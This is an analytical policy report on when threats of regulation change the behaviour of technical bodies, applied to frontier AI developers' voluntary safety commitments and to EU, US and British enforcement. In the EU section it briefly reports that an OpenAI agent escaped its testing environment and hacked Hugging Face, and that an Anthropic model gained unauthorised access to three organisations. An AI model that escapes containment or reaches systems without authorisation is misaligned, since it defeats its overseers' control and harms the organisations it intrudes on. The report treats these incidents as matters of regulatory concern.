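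Thirty cases are few, so each share needs a range around it. The usual textbook formula for a 95% interval is unreliable in small samples. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, show that with 18 cases and a true rate of 50%, it captures the truth only about 90% of the time. For 40 cases or fewer they recommend the Wilson interval or a close relative. If p is the observed share, n the number of cases and z is 1.96, the Wilson interval runs between

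(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Even if the 30 threats were a fair sample, the true success rate could be anywhere from 19% to 51% under the strict rule and from 49% to 81% under the loose one.

The table probably makes threats look more effective than they are, because it was collected by hand from episodes that somebody wrote about. It has eight accounting disputes, while Zeff's *Political Lobbying on Accounting Standards* (2025) discusses 35 instances of lobbying since the 1940s, usually with explicit or implied threats, in the United States, Britain and at the international board. In the 2018 version of their study, Bischof and colleagues found 49 bills in Congress since 1993 that proposed some alternative accounting treatment, and hardly anyone remembers most of them. If a successful threat is twice as likely as a failed one to get written up, correcting for that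 lowers the strict rate from 33% to 20%, and if it is four times as likely, to 11%. The Wilson interval accounts for chance but not for this bias.

Some errors make the estimated success rate too low, because the table leaves out private threats that worked and bodies that gave way in advance. Bischof and colleagues expect the FASB to give way in advance regularly, since it can guess when Congress or the SEC might overrule it. But for threats already made in public, an estimate of a third is more likely to be too high than too low.

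The scoring is also open to argument. If the voluntary bodies of 1952, 1967 and 1977 (the auditors' body) counted as full successes, the strict share would rise to 43%. Without the two ICANN decisions, it would be 29%. The FASB made small concessions in two disputes scored as "no change". It delayed the options rule and softened the merger rule by letting companies stop writing off goodwill in yearly instalments. Counting these concessions as changes would raise the loose share to 73%.

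The FASB and the British press account for six threats each. Earlier threats affect how a body treats later ones, so these cases aren't fully independent and the true ranges are wider than the formula gives. Without the press, the strict share changes only slightly, to 38%, but the loose share falls to 58%, because newspapers nearly always changed something.

A threat that "worked" did not necessarily cause the change. The evidence that it did is strongest for the two ASTM standards and the international board's 2008 amendment, and weaker for the phone chargers and .org.

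### The conditions one at a time

The next table counts strict successes among threats with and without each condition.

| Condition | With it | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ready fallback | 4 of 6 | 6 of 24 |
| Threatener able to act alone | 5 of 8 | 5 of 22 |
| Hold on the body's money or recognition | 2 of 5 | 8 of 25 |
| Deadline within 18 months | 2 of 4 | 8 of 26 |
| Demand the body can meet quickly | 7 of 16 | 3 of 14 |

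**Ability to act alone** has the most support. If the ten successes were spread randomly over the 30 threats, at least five would fall on these eight about 6% of the time. That is suggestive, but one such result isn't surprising when several conditions are tested. The press costs penalty is an exception, since ministers could bring it into force without anyone's permission and newspapers still refused to join an approved regulator. The 1993 options dispute is also an exception, because the board retreated even though the Senate couldn't have passed a law by itself.

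The effect of a **ready fallback** is hard to separate from that of the power to act alone, because all six threateners that had a fallback also had that power. A fallback can also make officials less patient. In the British food case, Ofcom could write television rules, and did so before the industry had changed enough to satisfy ministers. It is unclear whether the 2009 House threat should count as having a ready fallback. Bischof and colleagues point out that Congress's bank rescue law of October 2008 had already allowed the SEC to suspend fair-value accounting. But the SEC had advised against doing so, and the House couldn't force it to. Counting this case would change the results to 5 of 7 with a ready fallback and 5 of 23 without one.

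A **hold on a body's money or recognition** makes surprisingly little difference. The threatener had one in five cases: .xxx, the two EU disputes with the international board, the container and ETSI. The Commission had a hold on CEN, for instance, but couldn't get barge operators and road hauliers to agree on a container. Two of the pending cases are more direct tests, because the threat is aimed at the board's fee or its recognition. So far neither has produced a change that the threat clearly caused.

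Deadlines seem more likely to make a body act than to make it do what officials want. All four bodies with a near deadline did something, but Do Not Track ended in a change on paper and the newspapers' new commission failed its first review. The two successes, both in accounting during the financial crisis, also involved demands that a board could meet with one vote.

A **quick demand** is one the body can meet by its own decision within months, without new engineering or a deal between rivals. Quick demands succeeded about twice as often as slow ones. The clearest exceptions are the FASB's three refusals to drop proposals, on derivatives, mergers and, in 2004, options, even though dropping a proposal is about the easiest thing a board can do. The demands for ASTM crib and bed rail standards are also exceptions, because they were slow but still succeeded. Those standards took years to complete.

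A **believable promise to stop** is too subjective to score in most cases, because it depends on what people at the body thought, but the extreme cases are easier. In three cases the law protected a body or company that complied (the two ASTM standards and the press costs penalty), and two of these threats worked. In five cases the threatener offered no clear way out (the two campaigns at the UN and ITU, the auditors in 2002, the container and ETSI), and none worked. The Wilson interval for no successes in five runs from 0% to 43%. The textbook formula is unsuitable here because it gives an interval from 0% to 0%. The pattern is consistent but rests on very few cases, and knowing how a case ended may make it too easy to decide that the promise was never believable.

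### Pairs of similar cases

Counting how often threats worked means treating a dispute over bed rails as comparable to one over internet governance. Comparing pairs of cases that involve the same technical body, or the same party making the threat, partly avoids this problem.

The two options disputes score the same on everything in the table. In both, opponents needed a law, set no deadline and asked the board to drop a proposal. But the threat worked in 1994 and failed in 2004, so something missing from the list made the difference. It was most likely whether a powerful authority defended the body. The SEC and a Senate committee chairman supported the board in 2004, but not in 1994. ICANN's escapes in 2005 and 2012 fit this explanation, since the United States protected it both times. The 2009 case fits too, because the board gave way after the SEC had already recommended some of the changes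 that Congress wanted. This condition belongs on the list, but the same cases can't confirm it because it came from looking at their outcomes.

The EU's two disputes with the international board show that the ability to act alone isn't enough to make a threat work. But the fallback, the deadline and the difficulty of the demand all differed between the two disputes, so comparing them can't show which of these mattered.

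ICANN's two disputes of 2005 support the case for acting alone, but holding back one domain is a far smaller concession than handing over control of the root zone.

The European Commission twice threatened phone makers with legislation it could not pass alone. Only the second demand would have required Apple to give up its own socket, so the cost of complying (C in the earlier inequality) seems to explain the outcomes better than anything about the Commission does.

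### Combining the conditions

Conditions may matter only in combination, which counting cases one condition at a time would miss. *Qualitative Comparative Analysis for Qualitative Field Research* (Rubinson and Ragin 2025) recommends qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) for this problem when there are roughly 10 to 50 cases. The researcher groups cases by which conditions they have, then compares the outcomes within each group. If two groups differ in only one condition and have the same outcome, the researcher can drop that condition as irrelevant in that context.

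The table sorts cases by two yes-or-no conditions, the ability to act alone and a quick demand, which make four possible types. Six conditions would make 64, more than twice the number of cases. The table uses these two partly because they overlap less than the others.

| Type | Worked | Didn't work |
|---|---|---|
| Acts alone, quick demand | .xxx, asset reclassification 2008, .org | Press costs penalty |
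| Acts alone, slow demand | Cribs, bed rails | Food adverts, international board 2009 |
| Needs others, quick demand | Press 1962, ASA 1974, options 1993, bank losses 2009 | Press 1952, 1977, 1990 and 1993; derivatives, mergers, options 2003, ETSI |
| Needs others, slow demand | Chargers 2009 | Grid, auditors 1977 and 2002, options 1991, container, ICANN 2005 and 2012, Do Not Track, chargers 2018 |

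The success rate falls from three in four to one in two, then one in three, then one in ten. This is probably the most useful result in the sample. Threats have a poor record when the person making them needs other people's votes and demands something that takes years or requires a deal between competitors.

Every type contains both successes and failures, so in strict QCA terms no combination guarantees success or rules it out. The next step in QCA is to go back to the contradictory cases and look for what they have in common, as with the SEC's support for the FASB. Rubinson and Ragin say the technique only describes which combinations go with an outcome. It can't isolate the effect of one condition or explain why the pattern exists.

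Others are more critical of qualitative comparative analysis. Arel-Bundock (2022), in *The Double Bind of Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, used simulations to show that its algorithms often need large data sets to find even a fairly simple correct explanation. Hug (2013), in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, warned that using the method to explore data while ignoring measurement errors can lead to badly misleading conclusions.

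That could happen here. Parliament passed the press costs penalty, but ministers had to bring it into force, so one could reasonably say that neither could act alone. Changing that one debatable entry would make the top row three successes out of three, and QCA would then classify acting alone on a quick demand as sufficient for success.

### Which way the rules moved

A successful threat may not help the people the rules protect. Seven of the 30 threats were meant to loosen rules, and all seven were in accounting. Three succeeded: those over options in 1993, reclassified assets in 2008 and bank losses in 2009. Each let companies report higher profits than the stricter alternative would have. The only accounting threat meant to tighten a rule, Levin's in 1991, led to a disclosure in the notes to financial statements.

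Fifteen threats demanded stricter rules or oversight. The bodies changed something in 13 of these cases but gave officials most of what they wanted in only four. Demands for looser rules more often succeeded or failed outright, with three successes, three refusals and one compromise. Bodies have fewer ways to fake dropping a rule than to fake becoming stricter, which a newspaper industry, for example, can do by adding outsiders to a committee or renaming it. A threat aimed at tougher rules is therefore likely to produce some visible response, but that response is little evidence of whether conduct will change.

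In the accounting cases, government threats led to looser rules, so these cases are not evidence that governments can make technical bodies more careful. Looser rules aren't always worse. The 2009 change to the rules on bank losses had a decent accounting argument behind it, and some of the voluntary press reforms achieved very little.

### Borrowing a legislature's threat

Many of the accounting threats began with the companies that had to follow the rules. If a company objects during the board's consultation, the board can go ahead anyway. If the company persuades a member of Congress to object, the board has to consider its own survival. Zeff finds that critics of American accounting proposals have increasingly sought support from Congress in recent decades, typically arguing that a standard would damage the economy.

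Edward Yingling, then president of the American Bankers Association, later said of the 2009 hearing, "We worked that hearing", and described 20 members of Congress in a row telling the FASB to fix the problem. Bischof and colleagues searched for public statements on fair-value accounting from September 2008 to April 2009 and found that 139 of 434 House members had taken a position, nearly all of them against it. Links to the financial industry did much more to explain who got involved in spring 2009 than in autumn 2008.

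Industry money is only part of the explanation. In autumn 2008 the most conservative members were especially keen to relax the rules, because it looked like a way to help banks without a taxpayer bailout. In the options dispute, the members who joined the second House bill had about as many industry connections as the sponsors of the first, but they were more liberal. The second bill required companies to expense top executives' options, which gave critics of executive pay a reason to support it.

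Conceding to a borrowed threat often brings the board more relief than conceding to officials' own threats, because if companies started the complaint, satisfying them should end it. In the inequality, that means a low p1. When the threat is to make rules stricter, the industry will resist the concession and campaigners may want more afterwards. This might help explain why demands for looser rules succeeded somewhat more often (three in seven against four in fifteen), though the numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion. Even after a concession, the pressure may soon return, as it did when the European Commission sent the international board three new requests within weeks of the 2008 amendment.

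Companies don't ask politicians to intervene over every rule they dislike. *Accounting standard setting*, which models the choice, points out that doing so has drawbacks for the companies too. They generally want rule-making to stay in private hands, and lobbying against an accounting standard can make investors wonder what they are hiding. They should therefore do it only for rules that would cost them a lot. If so, the disputes that reach Congress are the ones where the industry is pushing hardest. The FASB still refused to give way in three of the five cases where members of Congress wanted it to drop or relax a rule.

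## What this means for voluntary frontier AI safety commitments

Since 2023, frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models, have made several rounds of public safety commitments. No law required most of them, but officials were usually discussing a possible law at the time. The developers therefore face much the same kind of pressure as accounting boards and advertisers, except that each developer mostly writes rules for itself.

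### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight commitments to the White House. They agreed, for example, to have testers attack their models before release, to share information about risks, and to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy of a model. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

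*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) quotes the Biden administration as promising to "take decisive action to keep Americans safe". The administration was also preparing an executive order. But no official seems to have publicly threatened the companies with a particular law if they refused to sign the commitments, so this was at most an anticipatory threat. The companies said they would follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, so nobody presented signing as a way to avoid regulation. The executive order required developers to report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

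At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, but some missed the deadline. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below certain limits. Each company chose its own limits, much as American food companies once decided for themselves which cereals were healthy.

Anthropic already had a framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy it published in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had also founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit association that publishes technical reports and helps its members exchange information about risks. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) reports that every major developer except xAI now belongs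 to it. The Forum has no legal authority and can't make anyone join.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but the AI Act already requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce serious risks, whether or not they sign. Following the code is one way to show that they comply. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta didn't sign, and Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security.

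### An average score of 53%

Wang and colleagues examined what the 16 signatories of the White House commitments had done by the end of 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and looked for evidence in documents the companies had published. Two researchers independently scored each company on every indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements.

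The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months earlier. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the other ten companies 41%. Membership may not explain the gap, because some commitments hardly apply to companies that mostly use other people's models.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none got full marks. One passage of the paper gives the average as 22.9%, but the companies' individual scores fit the lower figure. They averaged 34% on encouraging outsiders to report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, and no company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

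Some of the high scores are misleading. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-made sound and images, but half of them made no models that generate either and mostly got the points automatically. All 16 companies got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a government consortium, whether or not they shared anything there.

The low scores may be misleading too. Companies hadn't promised to publish most of this evidence, and a company that guards its model weights well has a good reason not to explain how. The scoring also involved a lot of judgement. The two researchers initially agreed on 76% of the combinations, but two people guessing at random with the same average score would have agreed on about half.

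More importantly, the scores don't show what the companies would have done anyway. Every signatory got a point for reporting what its models can do, but such reports also help sell the models. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, partly to clarify what they changed because of it. Without that evidence, nobody can say whether the White House commitments belong under "changed rule" or "change on paper".

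### The pause that Anthropic withdrew

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic withdrew that commitment on 24 February 2026. Its new policy separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

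When Anthropic (2026) announced the change, it admitted that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended. Anthropic also blamed an anti-regulatory political climate and said no company could meet some of the highest requirements alone. Protecting model weights against the most capable governments, for instance, would probably take help from national security agencies.

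Competition was another reason. Semafor quotes an Anthropic executive who said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

The old policy had some effect. Anthropic credits it with pushing the company to develop better filters against dangerous biological and chemical requests, and it activated stricter safeguards in May 2025. The new policy requires a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, and a public roadmap of nonbinding safety goals. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

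The withdrawal resembles what Héritier and Eckert found in European industry after companies had headed off a law. But in 2023 nobody had threatened Anthropic with a law to make it promise to pause. The company seems to have lost hope that governments would soon regulate its rivals, rather than lost its fear of regulation.

A company that wants its rivals to be bound by rules may welcome a law. Its loss from regulation (L in the earlier inequality) is then small or even negative, as it was for the road-and-rail firms in the container dispute, so a threat to regulate has little force. Thomas notes that the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for regulation. Threats could still influence their companies, because a company can want a law in general and dislike every bill that legislators actually write.

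The Next Web reported that on 30 November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that rival developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and go beyond each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate but objected that companies could easily game this measure. Such an agreement could remove the disadvantage of holding back alone, but because it would be voluntary, it would give companies little protection against a rival that left or never joined.

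### State laws and attempts to override them

Some American states have turned parts of these voluntary commitments into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. These laws draw on the companies' own frameworks, so voluntary commitments can matter even if the companies later weaken them. SB 53 still lets a company change its framework, including by promising less, as long as it publishes the new version and explains why.

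Federal politicians have tried to override state AI laws. A budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws, but the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove it. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Thomas argued in April 2026 that supporters of a federal override couldn't get one through Congress without help from people who want safety rules. The dispute still weakens any state's threat to regulate, because a company may hope that the federal government will override the law.

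### Three current threats

The table applies the conditions from the 30 earlier cases to the main threats that frontier developers face from the EU, the United States and Britain.

| | EU | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Manage serious risks as the AI Act requires | Give officials early access and limit risky launches | Accept human control, disclosure and independent checks |
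| Fallback | Fines, ordered changes, withdrawal of a model | Export controls | A possible bill |
| Power to act alone | Yes | Yes, unless a court objects | No |
| Deadline | Already passed for new models; August 2027 for older ones | The launch of each model | None, apart from Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 |
| Hold over the company | Access to the EU market | Access to foreign users, government contracts | Fairly weak |
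| Promise to stop | Fairly clear | Unclear | None |

#### The EU

The Commission is threatening to enforce an existing law, so the EU's data protection law is a better guide than the success rates for threats of new rules. That law's large fines led ICANN to change its register of domain owners.

The Commission's AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and the delay to the AI Act's high-risk duties didn't affect them. The office can now demand documents, evaluate models, require companies to reduce risks and, in serious cases, have a model withdrawn (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes the office as the only authority that can enforce these rules, so it doesn't need national regulators to agree.

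Companies also have a fairly clear way to avoid punishment. The code sets out what the office expects. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its first choice, with formal powers available if those aren't enough.

The AI Office quickly began using its powers, sending its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. During the summer an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing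 AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a blog post based on a Euronews report, adds that the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient.

Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. The Commission may soon test this. On 4 December, Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI could expect EU investigations.

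The threat of a fine gives companies a much stronger reason to improve their testing than to delay a product. Suppose a developer has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion and so faces a maximum fine of €600 million. Spending €60 million on better testing and reporting is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of that fine by more than 10 percentage points. If postponing a major model costs €500 million, it would have to cut the chance by more than 83 points. Having to withdraw a model could cost the company far more than a fine, but the office hasn't publicly used its power to require this of a major developer.

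The office may also hesitate. Soares reports that it has 145 staff, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, and that the Commission wants 38 more. After the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump warned that it would pay "a very big price." Even so, this is the most promising of the three threats for improving how companies assess risks and report incidents. It will probably do less to stop a major launch, unless the office shows it is willing to keep a model off the market.

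#### The United States

The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, tells agencies to design a voluntary framework and states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. Under the framework, developers would give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Officials would use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models to include.

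Developers had already influenced the order. CIO Dive reports that Trump scrapped an earlier version after the industry objected, and Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* says the draft had asked for 90 days. The demand also had some precedent, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had previously submitted models for federal testing, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

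On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the company had to suspend access for foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone else too. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after the company added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

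While the controls were in force, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the controls an implicit threat to all future frontier models. The center is a frequent critic of the administration, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes the arrangement as involuntary licensing in practice.

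Threats like this worked in three of the four earlier cases where an official could act alone and the body could comply quickly. OpenAI's limited launch looks like another success, though OpenAI had cooperated with federal testers before the controls and might have agreed to a request without a threat.

A company can't easily tell what would satisfy the government. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that officials finished the voluntary framework in August but didn't publish it. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still found it unclear which models the framework covered. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a series of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. But the government relented after Anthropic added safeguards, and it allowed a broad launch of GPT-5.6 in July, so developers have some reason to think that cooperating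 helps.

It is unclear whether the government could legally impose a compulsory permit system. Just Security argues that it would need authority from an existing law or a new act of Congress, and that courts would block the system without it. The government may be able to keep using export controls for individual models, but turning them into a general licensing system would be harder. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the order's classified test could support a mandatory system later, so the fallback may become stronger.

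This threat will probably keep leading companies to give early access and delay launches. It is less likely to make them safer in other ways, since the tests concentrate on hacking and outsiders can't see the standard. Political influence is another concern. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the federal centre for testing AI now report informally to the White House, which could make companies wonder whether a favourable decision depends on their test results or on their relations with the president.

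#### Britain

British ministers have barely threatened regulation. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In the Prime Minister's Office announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter reported that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had requested in September.

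Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models, but developers know that a bill isn't the government's next step. Because the promise dates from 2024, the threat of regulation may already be losing its effect, as threats to newspapers did. Ministers also haven't offered to drop the bill in return for specific action by companies. Britain has some influence because Google DeepMind is based in London, but most of the leading developers are American and earn most of their money outside Britain.

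The compact would need support from governments that want very different things, including the United States, China and Russia. Similar disagreements protected ICANN when groups of governments tried to take over its work. Of the ten earlier threats that needed other people's votes and made a slow demand, only one succeeded, and nothing about the British threat makes it look more promising than the nine that failed. The threat will probably lead to a joint statement, which could still be useful if other countries later base laws on it. To affect the companies sooner, Britain would do better to publish a short bill and say which concession would persuade it to drop the bill.

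### Where the comparison is weak

An accounting board can change a rule for everyone with one vote, whereas frontier developers are rivals that mostly make separate promises. Suppose a law would cost each of three developers $1 billion, and delaying their next models together would reduce the chance of the law from 60% to 10%. That reduction is worth $500 million to each company, so if a joint delay costs each of them $200 million, all three should accept it. But a company that delays alone might lose $2 billion as its customers leave, without making the law much less likely. None of them would then delay first, even if they all believed the threat.

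A government can reduce this problem by making the same demand of every developer at once. This is practical because there are few developers, and the Commission persuaded ten phone makers to sign one charger agreement in 2009. But competition law may discourage rivals from agreeing to delay their products, so officials would have to tell them what they can lawfully discuss. A foreign developer may also stay out. This is a bigger worry for a delay than for phone chargers because the companies that wait could lose their lead.

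AI capabilities also change much faster than cribs or company accounts. In the two years or more that ASTM needed for its crib standard, frontier developers may release several generations of models, so a rule could be obsolete before anyone adopts it. Technical bodies can act within days, as the international accounting board did in 2008, but the demand it faced was unusually simple. Officials who want a quick and lasting result should probably ask for something that stays useful as models improve, such as access for outside testers, rather than a particular safeguard. A success rate for threats to regulate AI should also use a much shorter time limit than five years, perhaps one year.

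A shortage of technical staff makes it harder for governments to carry out threats, but how much harder depends on what they have threatened to do. The Commerce Department does not need to write a technical rule to stop Anthropic from serving foreign users. Judging whether a new safeguard works is much harder, and an official who can't do that may accept a nominal change. Governments can partly make up for the shortage by hiring outsiders. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the AI Office can commission independent evaluations, with access to source code. Developers could also lend experts to a common inspection body, as nuclear operators do with INPO. But an AI developer may gain customers when a rival has an accident, so it has less reason than a nuclear operator to be strict with the others.

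### A self-regulator with a supervisor

Thomas proposes a way to deal with rivalry, speed and staffing together. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates more than 3,000 American brokerage firms under the SEC's supervision. Brokerage firms have to join, and FINRA can fine or expel them. Minor rule changes can take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them.

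Under the proposal, Congress would create a new agency and require developers above certain thresholds, such as for computing power or revenue, to join a self-regulatory organisation. The agency would recognise the Frontier Model Forum as that organisation. Each company would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors, and company fees would pay staff market wages. The agency would have the final say over rules and penalties. For example, if a model scored above a set level on a test of biological risk, its developer would have to pass further tests before launch. The organisation could suspend the model if the developer released it without passing them, and the agency might be able to sue if the organisation did nothing.

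Giving safety commitments a legal basis would remove the main disadvantage of being careful, because rivals would face the same rules. It would also let companies coordinate without breaking competition law. The history of American auditing supports compulsory powers and secure funding, both of which the auditors' own oversight board lacked. The power grid is a more encouraging precedent for a supervised private body, though its mandatory standards were slow to cover freezing weather.

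The organisation would have perhaps a dozen members, and those that are among the world's richest companies might dominate it. Thomas suggests independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and an agency that is willing to intervene, and argues that supervisors can watch a dozen firms more closely than 3,000. That is plausible if the agency has enough experts of its own. The claim that compliance costs won't keep competitors out, since frontier models already cost billions of dollars, is less convincing for a small developer that has only just crossed the threshold.

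Competition was only part of the reason Anthropic dropped its commitment, though Thomas argues that it left the company no choice. The thresholds were also hard to apply, and a self-regulatory organisation would find them just as hard until someone developed better tests. The proposal would at least let several companies and an agency work on those tests together.

Thomas considers this the most politically viable form of regulation, because safety advocates would get binding rules and companies would help write them. But it needs an act of Congress, which has been the hardest condition to meet in most of the American cases. Even before a finished bill passed, officials could offer to drop it if the companies gave the Forum real powers by contract, although developers that want their rivals bound might prefer the bill.

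### A checklist for officials

Before threatening a frontier developer, an official should have:

- a demand that an outsider can check, such as "give these testers two weeks with the finished model before launch"
- a fallback that the official can use alone, or a realistic count of the votes it needs
- staff or contractors who can tell whether the company has complied
- a date tied to something the company cares about, such as its next major launch
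- a written statement of what will end the threat, agreed with any other authority that could regulate anyway
- the same demand for every important rival, with legal advice on what they may agree together
- someone to keep checking after the threat ends
- a real willingness to carry it out

A signature, a new forum or a longer safety framework is weak evidence that a company has changed. Better evidence would include:

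- a launch that the company delayed, restricted or cancelled because of a test result, with records showing what it had planned before the threat
- safeguards that independent testers tried to defeat, with the results published even when they are embarrassing
- outside reviewers who saw the unredacted evidence and could publish their disagreements
- a difference between companies that faced the threat and similar ones that didn't
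- a promise that the company still keeps a year later, after a rival has released a more capable model without making the same promise
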